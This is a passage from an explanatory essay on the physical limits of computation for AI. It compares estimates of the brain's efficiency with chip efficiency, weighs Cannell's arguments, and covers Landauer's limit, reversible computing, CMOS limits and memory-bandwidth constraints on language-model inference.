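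Joseph Carlsmith surveyed the evidence in a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Many of his estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be necessary at under 10 percent. Cannell's figures, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), are about 10^14 operations per second at synapses, equivalent to perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s on a chip that also has to process the inactive connections. Dividing each estimate by 20 watts gives the energy efficiency that a brain would have if it performed that many operations:

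| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers, 2015 | at least 10^21 | at least 5 × 10^19 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Cannell, active synapses | 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Cannell, chip equivalent | 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |

The most efficient AI chips of 2024 peaked at about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. They were more efficient than the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but more than a thousand times less efficient than the high end. This range is too wide for a comparison with the brain to establish how much more efficient chips could become.

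The figure in Dettmers's row is also higher than Forethought's estimate of the Landauer limit for chips that erase bits, which is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. A brain made of such circuits could not perform that many operations on 20 watts. The figure could still be right as an estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, because a digital computer may need many steps to reproduce one physical event in a cell. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computation, considered Landauer's limit a strong concern for anyone who thinks that replicating the brain's computation takes far more than 10^22 FLOP/s. He also expected estimates based on the limit to be much too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fiber that carries its output.

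### Simulating a brain and matching it

An accurate simulation of a brain would have the brain's abilities, so the computation it requires is an upper bound on what is needed to match them. To show that computers cannot match the brain, Dettmers needs a lower bound, which can be far lower. For example, a person simulating a pocket calculator with pencil and paper, one logic gate at a time, might take hours to multiply two numbers, but could do it in a minute by long multiplication.

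Similar shortcuts exist for parts of the brain. Cannell describes the retina's processing as mostly a simple filter that compares the brightness of each point with its surroundings. A camera chip can apply such a filter with a few operations per pixel, without modeling any cells. Brain circuits also had to be made of living cells, run on little energy, and fit in a head that could pass through the birth canal.

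A chatbot uses about 10^14 FLOP to write a typical reply. Suppose a person needs three minutes to write something similar. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, the person's brain performs about 2 × 10^17 operations in that time, roughly 2,000 times as many as the chatbot. At Dettmers's rate, it performs about two billion times as many. The comparison is loose, because the brain is also seeing, hearing and moving the hands. But for many kinds of writing, a computer evidently does not need to run anything like a full simulation of the writer.

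Learning takes far more computation than writing a reply. Cannell multiplies his rates by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, and gets 10^23 to 10^25 operations for a human's training. Allowing for differences between brains and GPUs, he estimates that training a human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Dettmers's rate would give 10^30 over the same period. Recent frontier models used around 10^26 FLOP or less and already match specialists on many tasks, which fits Cannell's range much better than Dettmers's figure.

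### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional learning machine can be with 10 watts. If so, hardware will have little room to improve once it matches the brain, and a sudden leap far beyond human intelligence becomes less likely. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it.

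Cannell estimates the minimum energy for the brain's two main jobs, sending signals and combining them at synapses. He works in electronvolts (1 eV = 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Landauer's limit is about 0.02 eV at room temperature, but Cannell argues that a bit with so little energy would flip at random about half the time, and that a reliable bit needs up to 1 eV. Sending a signal also takes energy for every nanometer of wire, which he estimates at about 1 watt for all of the brain's wiring, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

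For synapses, Cannell assumes that each operation resembles a multiplication of 8-bit numbers. The brain represents such numbers by amounts of electric charge, and he calculates that this precision takes about 100,000 charged particles at about 0.1 eV each:

> 100,000 × 0.1 eV = 10,000 eV ≈ 1.6 × 10^-15 joules
>
> 10^14 operations per second × 1.6 × 10^-15 joules ≈ 0.16 watts

If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the estimate rises to 1.6 watts. Wiring and synapses together therefore need between a few tenths of a watt and a few watts. Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, and concludes that a brain of this size is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

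Cannell explains the brain's slowness in the same way. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second. For a given power, a designer can choose a large, slow memory or a small, fast one, and Cannell argues that a learning machine gains more from the large one. A 2021 GPU could do arithmetic at about the brain's rate, but it used roughly 300 watts and had less than a thousandth of the memory required.

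Cannell was arguing mainly against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Yudkowsky pointed out that neurons pump thousands of ions across their membranes to prepare each stretch of fiber for its next signal. Cannell replied that a millionfold improvement would leave only about 1 eV for each synaptic operation, too little for a conventional computer to do the same job reliably.

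### Replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a forum post by DaemonicSigil, disputes the thermodynamics behind an energy estimate attributed to Cannell. A reliable bit may need 1 eV to hold its state, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Only the 0.02 eV of Landauer's limit has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Physics also doesn't require a computer to represent numbers by amounts of charge. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers at 0.32 eV, about 20,000 times less than the 6,000 eV attributed to Cannell. To reach 0.32 eV, however, a circuit would have to erase nothing in the intermediate steps, as in reversible computing. Ordinary digital multipliers erase many bits in those steps.

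Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. He thinks reversible computers could eventually do better but may never be practical. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, which announced a contest to test his claims, accordingly places the brain near the frontier "for practical 10W computers". On that frontier, designers can improve one feature only by making another worse. The claim therefore concerns the best version of a familiar design, and it depends on judgments about which alternatives engineers can build.

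The wiring estimate has problems even for conventional machines. Cannell treats a wire as a chain of nanometer-long pieces that each lose energy copying the bit to the next. Byrnes objected that the voltage along a short wire on a chip rises everywhere at practically the same moment, so the pieces never hold different bits and nothing needs copying. Another contestant, spxtr, calculated that a 100-meter coaxial cable could in theory lose about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimeter, while Cannell's minimum was about 10. That calculation assumes an almost perfect receiver. At a modest 5 billion bits per second, the cable would still lose only about 2 femtojoules. Cannell responded that the pieces should be longer in thick wires, and that his model then gives the right answer for the cable. But if their length depends on the wire, one nanometer can't be used to set a minimum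 for all wires.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that the debate drew more than 100 technical comments. The organizer, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more skeptical of them and judged the model of wires likely invalid, but he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. Those points are the stronger part of the case because they do not depend on the brain being close to a thermodynamic limit.

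Even if Cannell is right about 10-watt computers, AI systems do not have to run on 10 watts. By his figures, a brain-like computer that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would use about 10 kilowatts. Cooling something that compact would be difficult, but a one-gigawatt site could power 100,000 of them. Critics similarly argued that companies can buy more ordinary hardware. Cannell replied in 2023 that supply would grow slowly. He put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million, enough for about 10^26 FLOP a day. Three years later, Colossus 2 alone has the computing capacity of 1.5 million such chips.

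## Landauer's limit and the minimum energy of computation

The dispute over the brain's efficiency and any ceiling on FLOP per joule both depend on the minimum energy that computation physically requires. Estimates usually start from Landauer's limit, which says that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. The limit gives a ceiling on AI only when combined with a count of the bits that a machine has to erase.

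### Halving the states of a memory

Imagine a memory made of a box that holds a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. A molecule on the left means 0, and one on the right means 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left wherever it started. A device can do this by removing the partition and slowly pushing in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A gas of one molecule in volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, so the piston does this much work:

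> work = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The temperature stays the same, so the molecule gains no energy and all of the work leaves the box as heat.

The second law of thermodynamics gives the same answer for any kind of memory. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in. Erasure reduces W from two to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and heat Q raises their entropy by Q/T:

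> Q/T ≥ k ln 2, so Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The kT ln 2 minimum does not apply to resetting a bit of known value, because the device can move the molecule across without compressing anything. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that the heat divided by the temperature must at least equal the drop in Shannon entropy, which measures uncertainty about the system's state. If 90 percent of the bits in a memory are 0, each holds only 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the minimum falls to 47 percent of kT ln 2. Reaching that minimum requires an eraser designed for that mixture, since one designed for equal numbers of 0s and 1s still releases the full kT ln 2. Two bits that always match contain one bit of uncertainty between them,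 but a device that erases them separately must release at least 2kT ln 2, twice the minimum for erasing them together.

### Experiments and Norton's objection

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a glass bead two micrometers wide, suspended in water. A laser created two wells where the bead could rest, representing 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead into one of them, and raised the barrier again. They used the bead's movements to calculate the heat released. As they lengthened the cycle to tens of seconds, the average heat approached kT ln 2, with the excess roughly inversely proportional to the cycle's duration. In 2014, Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely with a different kind of trap. Single erasures sometimes took less work than kT ln 2, but the average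 did not. A control experiment that moved the particle in similar ways without reducing its number of possible states needed almost no work when done slowly.

These experiments measured only the heat from the bead. The lasers and electronics used vastly more energy.

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, has argued since 2005 that the usual derivations of the limit are unsound because they treat an unknown bit like a molecule that is free to move throughout the whole box. A stored molecule is confined to one half of the box, whether or not anyone knows which half. Moving it from the right half to the left doesn't change the volume available to it, so the entropy of that one memory need not fall.

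James Ladyman and colleagues replied in 2007 that the same erasure procedure has to work whichever value is stored. If it took less than kT ln 2 of work on average, someone could let a molecule expand from the left half into the whole box, collect kT ln 2 of work, put the partition back and erase the resulting random bit using less work than they had collected. Repeating the cycle would turn heat into work without limit, which the second law forbids. Norton answered that the cycle assumes a one-molecule gas can expand without wasting energy, and that random thermal motion prevents this.

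That answer leads to Norton's other objection, that at the scale of molecules any step can run backward by chance. For the odds of finishing a step to be 20 to 1, it must create at least k ln 20 of entropy, or about 3kT of heat, more than four times kT ln 2. If Norton is right, this heat matters more than the heat from erasure, and reversible computing must produce it too. But the minimum applies to each driven step, however many bits the step moves, so in principle one clock pulse could spread the heat over millions of gates. Present chips use far more energy than either amount, so the dispute does not affect them.

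### The cost of speed and reliability

Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers" because it allows unlimited time and any physical process at all. They review newer results that put a price on such constraints. For speed, one of these is:

> extra entropy ≥ k × D² / (2A)

D is the total change in the probabilities of the memory's states, which is 1 for erasing a random bit. A is the average number of jumps between states during the erasure. A memory that averages 100 jumps must create at least 0.005k of extra entropy. One that averages a single jump must create at least 0.5k, which adds 0.5kT of heat to the 0.69kT of Landauer's limit. Faster erasure leaves time for fewer jumps. Digital chips also repeat the same physical process at every clock tick, which wastes energy whenever the probabilities of the chip's states change between ticks.

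Reliability requires an energy barrier between 0 and 1. Chen, Ahsan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Energy-dissipation Lower-bounds for Neuromorphic Learning-in-memory*, give its height as:

> E = kT ln(1/δ)

where δ is the rate at which the memory leaks, as a share of its maximum rate of change. If δ is one half, E is kT ln 2. If δ is 10^-15, E is 35kT, or about 0.9 electronvolts (eV), close to the 1 eV that Cannell uses for a reliable bit. Real memory devices have much higher barriers, typically around 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) when they store charge, which is over three million times kT ln 2. Ordinary circuits turn the barrier energy into heat each time they change a bit.

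Biology shows that a working machine can come close to the limit. According to Wolpert and colleagues, ribosomes, which read genetic code to build proteins, use no more than about ten times Landauer's minimum energy for the decoding they perform.

### From bits to FLOP

Forethought reasons that an operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, so it must lose at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 erasures per operation to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure of 10^13 for present chips.

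A real multiplier erases far more than 10 bits, because it consists of logic gates, most of which take in two bits and put out one. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) estimates that multiplying two floating-point numbers takes about 325 gates in one common 8-bit format and about 584 for 16-bit numbers. If each gate erases one bit, the ceiling for 8-bit numbers falls to about 10^18 FLOP per joule. If erasing each bit reliably also takes 1 eV, the ceiling falls to 2 × 10^16, only about 2,000 times the present figure.

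Forethought's count could also be too high. AI chips mostly multiply a number by a weight and add the product to a running total. With whole numbers and no rounding, this step loses no information as long as the number and the weight stay in memory, because subtracting the product undoes it. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes 2 billion operations. Even if the computer then erases both matrices, it erases only 16 million bits, or 0.008 bits per operation.

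The table applies these counts to the example of one gigawatt for 100 days:

| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Maximum FLOP per joule | FLOP from 1 gigawatt in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication that erases only its inputs | 0.008 | 4 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^38 |
| Forethought's estimate | 10 | 3 × 10^19 | 3 × 10^35 |
| One bit per gate, 8-bit numbers | 325 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^33 |
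| One bit per gate, 16-bit numbers | 584 | 6 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^33 |
| One bit per gate, 8-bit numbers, 1 eV per bit | 325 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^32 |

These ceilings all use the same law but differ by a factor of about two million because they make different assumptions about what happens to intermediate results. The bits inside a multiplier depend entirely on its inputs, so a circuit could in principle undo them instead of erasing them. Forethought's estimate assumes a machine that does this almost perfectly inside each operation, while the gate counts assume one that never does it, like ordinary chips.

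The number of gates is a design choice. For whole multiply-and-add units, *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) finds that a common 8-bit floating-point format needs 53 percent more gates than 8-bit integers, or 183 percent more if the running total has 32 bits. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* proposes an approximate multiplication that needs about 157 gates instead of 325. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) proposes rounding a model's weights to steps of roughly the square root of two, so that a chip can shift and add instead of multiplying. In the paper's simple model of the hardware, this halves the hardware needed for a 4-bit multiplier. In a language model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on a set of reasoning tests was only 0.4 percentage points lower than with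 ordinary 4-bit integers.

### Three published gaps

Published estimates of the distance to Landauer's limit range from almost nothing to 20 orders of magnitude. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, put the brain's power for computing at 1.26 times the limit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the brain about six orders of magnitude away. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, put AI hardware 10^19 to 10^20 times away. Each divides the energy a system uses by kT ln 2 times a number of bits:

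| Source | Work counted | Bits charged | Energy or power used | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Guo | Brain, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 128 per operation | 3 watts | 1.26 |
| Sharma | Brain, 10^16 FLOP/s | 1 per operation | 20 watts | 7 × 10^5 |
| Litowitz and colleagues | Language model, one token | 12 per token | 1.8 joules | 5 × 10^19 |

The two results for the brain differ by a factor of about 500,000, and three differences in the table account for all of it. Ma and Guo's rate of operations is 624 times Sharma's, they count the energy for 128 times as many bits per operation, and they include only the 3 watts that they attribute to computing and communication.

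Ma and Guo's rate of operations is the weakest of these premises. They derive it from an estimate of how many patterns of activity the brain's neurons could store. For this estimate, they assume that neurons can distinguish times as short as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, although a nerve signal lasts about a millisecond. They treat the result's closeness to Landauer's limit as support for their model, but that closeness depends heavily on their choices. Their conservative storage estimate is about 900 times lower and would put the brain more than 1,000 times above the limit. With the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considered probably sufficient, the brain would be about 8,000 times above it.

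Sharma compares the brain's floating-point operations per joule with bit erasures per joule, which treats each operation as one bit erasure. He acknowledges that the units do not strictly match, since a single operation changes many bits. Counting 325 erasures per operation, as for an 8-bit multiplier, would reduce his gap from a factor of about 700,000 to about 2,000.

Litowitz and colleagues calculate the minimum energy per token from the output alone. A token is a piece of a word, and they use 12 bits as a working estimate of the information it contains, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules. But they also note that a model performs about 10^12 operations to produce a token. At 10 erasures per operation, the minimum rises to about 3 × 10^-8 joules, and the gap between the minimum and actual energy use shrinks to a factor of about 60 million. At 325 erasures, the factor is about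 two million. Their larger, output-only gap is a fair comparison with a machine that could undo all of its intermediate work, but it does not show how much an ordinary chip could improve.

The minimum energy also depends on what counts as part of the machine. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* proves that a machine supplied with unlimited blank memory can record any amount of data with practically no heat. It copies each bit into a blank one, and because this step is reversible, it has no minimum energy. Blanking the memory takes energy outside the machine, and the limit applies to the machine itself once it has to erase and reuse that memory.

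### The limit for present transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present type of chip could improve. CMOS is the technology behind practically all processors. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

> energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

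Q is the heat from one switch, N the number of transistors switched per operation, C the capacitance of a meter of wire (the charge it takes per volt), L the length of wire per switch, and V the voltage. The model assumes one wire per switch. Ho and colleagues chose a range for each quantity:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
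| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads per meter |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometers |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lower estimate of heat per switch is about ten times Landauer's limit because a transistor has to hold its state reliably. The lower estimate of the number of switches comes from a real design for a 4-bit multiplier, with 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits. It needs about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch in a typical operation. The upper estimate allows for control circuits and similar overhead, which is large in practice. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800.

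At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, switching and wiring each take about 5 × 10^-17 joules, which allows roughly 10^16 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations of values and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. This mean is lower because the two energies add, so a high value for either limits efficiency. Assuming energy grows with the square of the number of bits, they converted this to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

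At that average, one gigawatt for 100 days gives about 2.5 × 10^30 16-bit FLOP. If efficiency keeps rising by 40 percent a year, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years. The 4-bit comparison leaves room for a similar improvement, about 120-fold, since Sharma lists Nvidia's 2024 B200 chip at a peak of about 4 × 10^13 operations per joule. That peak counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

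Ho and colleagues limit their estimate to chips that are digital, represent data by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, contain no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and turn the energy of each switch into heat. This excludes analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible chips. The 200-fold figure is therefore an informed forecast for one family of machines, and Forethought uses it that way.

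### Whether wires have a minimum energy

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts the minimum energy to send a bit along a wire at 1 eV per nanometer. This is roughly 100 femtojoules per millimeter, or about 10 at low voltage with complex error correction. His main evidence is that real wires on chips use about this much.

Standard circuit theory predicts the same amount for a different reason. Charging a wire takes an energy of about CV². With the typical capacitance that Ho and colleagues give, 0.2 picofarads per millimeter:

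> at 0.7 volts: 2 × 10^-13 × 0.49 ≈ 100 femtojoules per millimeter
>
> at 0.1 volts: 2 × 10^-13 × 0.01 = 2 femtojoules per millimeter
>
> at 0.7 millivolts: 2 × 10^-13 × 4.9 × 10^-7 ≈ 0.0001 femtojoules per millimeter

The match with real chips therefore isn't evidence for Cannell's theory over the standard one, in which the energy falls with the square of the voltage. Chips use high voltages because an ordinary transistor needs roughly half a volt to switch cleanly between on and off at room temperature, whereas a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the electrical noise in a wire. Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, has long drawn attention to this mismatch, which increases energy use by a factor of about a million.

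To exploit it, engineers would need a switch that responds to millivolts, or a tiny voltage converter at every transistor. Researchers have worked on several candidates, including microscopic mechanical relays and transistors based on quantum tunneling, but none is ready to replace ordinary transistors in mass-produced processors. Cannell exempts optical and superconducting links from his minimum but considers them impractical for the short, dense wiring within a chip, partly because light's wavelength is about 1,000 times that of the electrons in a wire.

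The critics are right that moving a bit does not erase it, so Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for each millimeter a bit travels. Cannell's figure is still a reasonable guide for wires that connect ordinary transistors at ordinary voltages. Ho and colleagues expect the capacitance of those wires to fall at most tenfold.

### Reversible computing

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing its intermediate results. The computer records every step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backward, which returns the record to its blank state. This roughly doubles the number of steps.

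The record can be enormous. A chatbot reply takes about 10^14 operations, and saving 325 bits for each would fill about 4 petabytes, some 50,000 times the memory of an H100. Bennett later reduced the memory by saving only occasional snapshots. To cover two segments of a calculation, the computer runs the first, runs the second, and then undoes the first, which makes three runs in place of two. Applying the same trick to ever longer segments gives:

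> 2^n segments take 3^n runs and at most n + 1 snapshots

For 1,024 segments (n = 10), the computer needs only 11 snapshots but takes 58 times as many steps, so the method saves energy only if each step uses less than 1/58 of the usual amount.

Besides avoiding erasure, the circuit must stop wasting energy in other ways. An ordinary circuit connects a wire suddenly to its full voltage, and about half of the energy supplied turns to heat. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, the heat is about:

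> (RC/t) × CV²

where R is the resistance and C now stands for the capacitance of the whole wire. Running ten times slower cuts the heat per operation tenfold. To do the same work in the same time, however, a company needs ten times as many circuits. At 2023 prices, Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Doubling the hardware to halve the energy would have cost $30,000 to save $1,500. Reversible chips will make economic sense only if hardware becomes much cheaper relative to power, or if a site cannot get more power at any price. Slowing down also has a limit, because transistors leak current for as long as they are on.

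Michael Frank, an engineer who worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, has argued for decades that general-purpose digital computing can keep gaining efficiency only if it becomes reversible. He later joined Vaire Computing, a startup that set out in 2025 to test the idea with a chip designed to recover part of the energy used by a small arithmetic circuit. Building a competitive AI processor would be much harder, since it would also need reversible memory, efficient power supplies that take energy back, and new design software.

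Wolpert and colleagues point out that even a perfect reversible computer must dissipate some energy over a full cycle, in which a new input overwrites the old one, although a single run can in principle dissipate none. A chatbot's prompt and reply might come to tens of thousands of bits, which is negligible next to the trillions of operations behind each token. Speed and precision would still require energy, so the practical ceiling for reversible machines, which nobody has reliably estimated, would depend on how slowly their owners were willing to run them.

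### Quantum and gravitational bounds

Limits from quantum mechanics and gravity are far higher. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinguishable states per second, where h is Planck's constant. E includes the energy of the system's mass, and the system does not have to use it up. Litowitz and colleagues cite a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that one kilogram of matter could perform at most about 10^51 operations per second. The one-gigawatt site, at 10^12 FLOP per joule, performs 10^21 FLOP per second.

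The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein derived from the physics of black holes, limits the information in a sphere of radius R containing energy E to 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a radius of ten centimeters, the limit is about 3 × 10^42 bits. An Nvidia H100 GPU has less than 10^12 bits of main memory.

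## Memory bandwidth and the cost of moving data

Today's chips are far from Landauer's limit, but many are already limited by how fast data can reach their arithmetic units. This limit largely determines how quickly a chatbot can write. It is also the basis of Dettmers's argument that AI hardware has almost stopped improving.

### The memory hierarchy and the roofline model

AI companies do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), which keep data in several kinds of memory. The largest is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips next to the processor. To multiply two matrices, a GPU copies them from HBM into a cache on the processor. It then copies pieces into small memories beside each group of arithmetic units, and finally into registers, which feed the multipliers. Each kind of memory is smaller and faster than the one before. Data on another GPU has to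 come over a network link, which is slower than HBM.

Nvidia's H100 can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers but can read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from HBM, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it must do about 600 operations with every byte it reads. The number of operations that a program does per byte from memory is its arithmetic intensity. The roofline model uses it to estimate a chip's speed:

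> speed = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line rises and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner is called the ridge point. Adding bandwidth increases speed only at intensities below that point, and adding arithmetic units does so only above it.

In *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)*, Ramkumar, Bharadwaj and Hameed (2026) put the ridge point for 16-bit numbers at 153 operations per byte for the A100 and 295 for its successor, the H100. They analyzed a program that lets a robot predict the results of its actions. Its steps had intensities between 0.4 and 16 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth would limit it on either chip. When they ran it on an older GPU, the T4, the board drew 68 of its rated 70 watts although most of its arithmetic units should have been idle, so waiting for data evidently saves little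 power.

Large matrix multiplications have high intensity because they use each number many times. Multiplying two n × n matrices of one-byte numbers takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 3n² bytes, so the intensity is at most 2n/3. That maximum reaches the H100's balance of 600 when n is about 900. If the matrices do not fit in the processor's own fast memory, the GPU has to read some numbers repeatedly. Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved in 1981 that the standard method must then move at least about n³/√S numbers, where S is the number of values the fast memory can hold. Quadrupling the fast memory therefore halves the minimum traffic.

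Hong and Kung's bound gives the minimum amount of data that any machine using the standard method must move. It doesn't limit how fast a machine can move that data, and no law of physics sets the H100's memory bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes per second.

### Tokens per second from one chip

A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the weights (the model's adjustable numbers, also called parameters) that the model uses. Suppose that a model uses 100 billion weights of one byte each, and that the chip reads 8 terabytes per second:

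> 8 × 10^12 bytes per second / 10^11 bytes per token = 80 tokens per second

One user can get at most 80 tokens per second from this chip, however many arithmetic units it has. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, so at that rate the chip performs 1.6 × 10^13 operations per second. If its peak is 4 × 10^15, roughly what Nvidia's B200 offers for 8-bit numbers, it uses only 0.4 percent of its capacity.

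Batching raises total throughput because the chip can read a weight once and use it to compute the next token for many users at the same time. In this example, 250 users could each get 80 tokens per second, or 20,000 in total, before the arithmetic units became the limit. Dettmers notes that efficient service therefore requires many users, which favors large companies, although he thinks better software could remove much of their advantage.

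Each user's conversation adds data that batching cannot share. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for every new token, the chip stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size depends on the model's design. At an assumed 50 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 5 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of it to produce that user's next token, and the data is of no use to anyone else:

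> time per token = (100 GB + users × 5 GB) / 8,000 GB per second

| Users | Tokens per second for each | Total | Total if nobody had stored context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 76 | 80 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 960 |
| 100 | 13 | 1,333 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1,569 | 20,000 |

With stored context, reading the caches alone limits the total to 1,600 tokens per second. The caches for 100 users would also take up 500 gigabytes, more than one GPU holds.

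AI agents make this worse because they accumulate text as they work through long tasks. NVIDIA (2026) describes an industry benchmark in which the median context for coding and office tasks grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. With the same growth, the cache in the example above would grow from 1.5 to 10 gigabytes.

The limit of 80 tokens per second applies to one chip, and a company can divide a model among several. The Chinese company DeepSeek runs its V3 model on groups of at least 320 GPUs when generating text, according to a company report quoted by a commenter on the forum thread *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the weights could read them in 1.6 milliseconds instead of 12.5, which would allow 640 tokens per second for one user. But the chips also have to combine their results, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph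 use a figure of about 10 microseconds for each time eight linked GPUs do this. If a model has 100 layers and the chips combine results twice per layer, that adds 2 milliseconds per token and reduces the speed to about 280 tokens per second. Dividing the model among more chips would shorten the reading time but not the time spent combining results.

### Dettmers's argument about hardware

Dettmers starts from the premise that useful computation requires bringing information together from a distance and transforming it locally. Smaller transistors made the local part very efficient but helped much less with movement. He gives the example of caches, which all use the same technology but become slower as they get larger because the data is farther from the processor. Memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. He writes that a manufacturer could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but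 memory could not supply it with data.

He then argues that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018", and that designers have since relied on one-off features. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices), HBM, hardware for copying blocks of data, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. He concludes from his own research on number formats that any further change to them would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He still expects better HBM and better ways to package chips together, but he thinks improvements in how whole racks of chips work together will run out in 2026 or 2027.

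Dettmers also considers the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, close to physically optimal because it combines simple local computation with a simple way of pooling distant information. If neither chips nor designs improve much, companies can only buy more hardware. Steady gains from scaling require exponentially more computation. In the past, cheaper chips helped offset that cost. Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that without them, "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained.

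This argument is strongest on precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the size of each number twice, and only two more halvings are possible before numbers reach a single bit. The rest of the history fits the argument less well. Nvidia's P100 already had 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016, and the V100 added tensor cores in 2017, so these features cannot explain progress after 2018. In figures that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph collected, 16-bit speed still rose eightfold from the V100 to the H100, while memory bandwidth rose 3.7-fold. Prices also rose, so the gain per dollar was smaller.

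HBM is also more than a one-time improvement, since each generation has been faster than the last. Even a series of one-time improvements may continue for a long time, as it did in optical lithography. But the slower growth of bandwidth supports Dettmers's view that moving data is the harder problem.

### Whether movement cost grows with the square of distance

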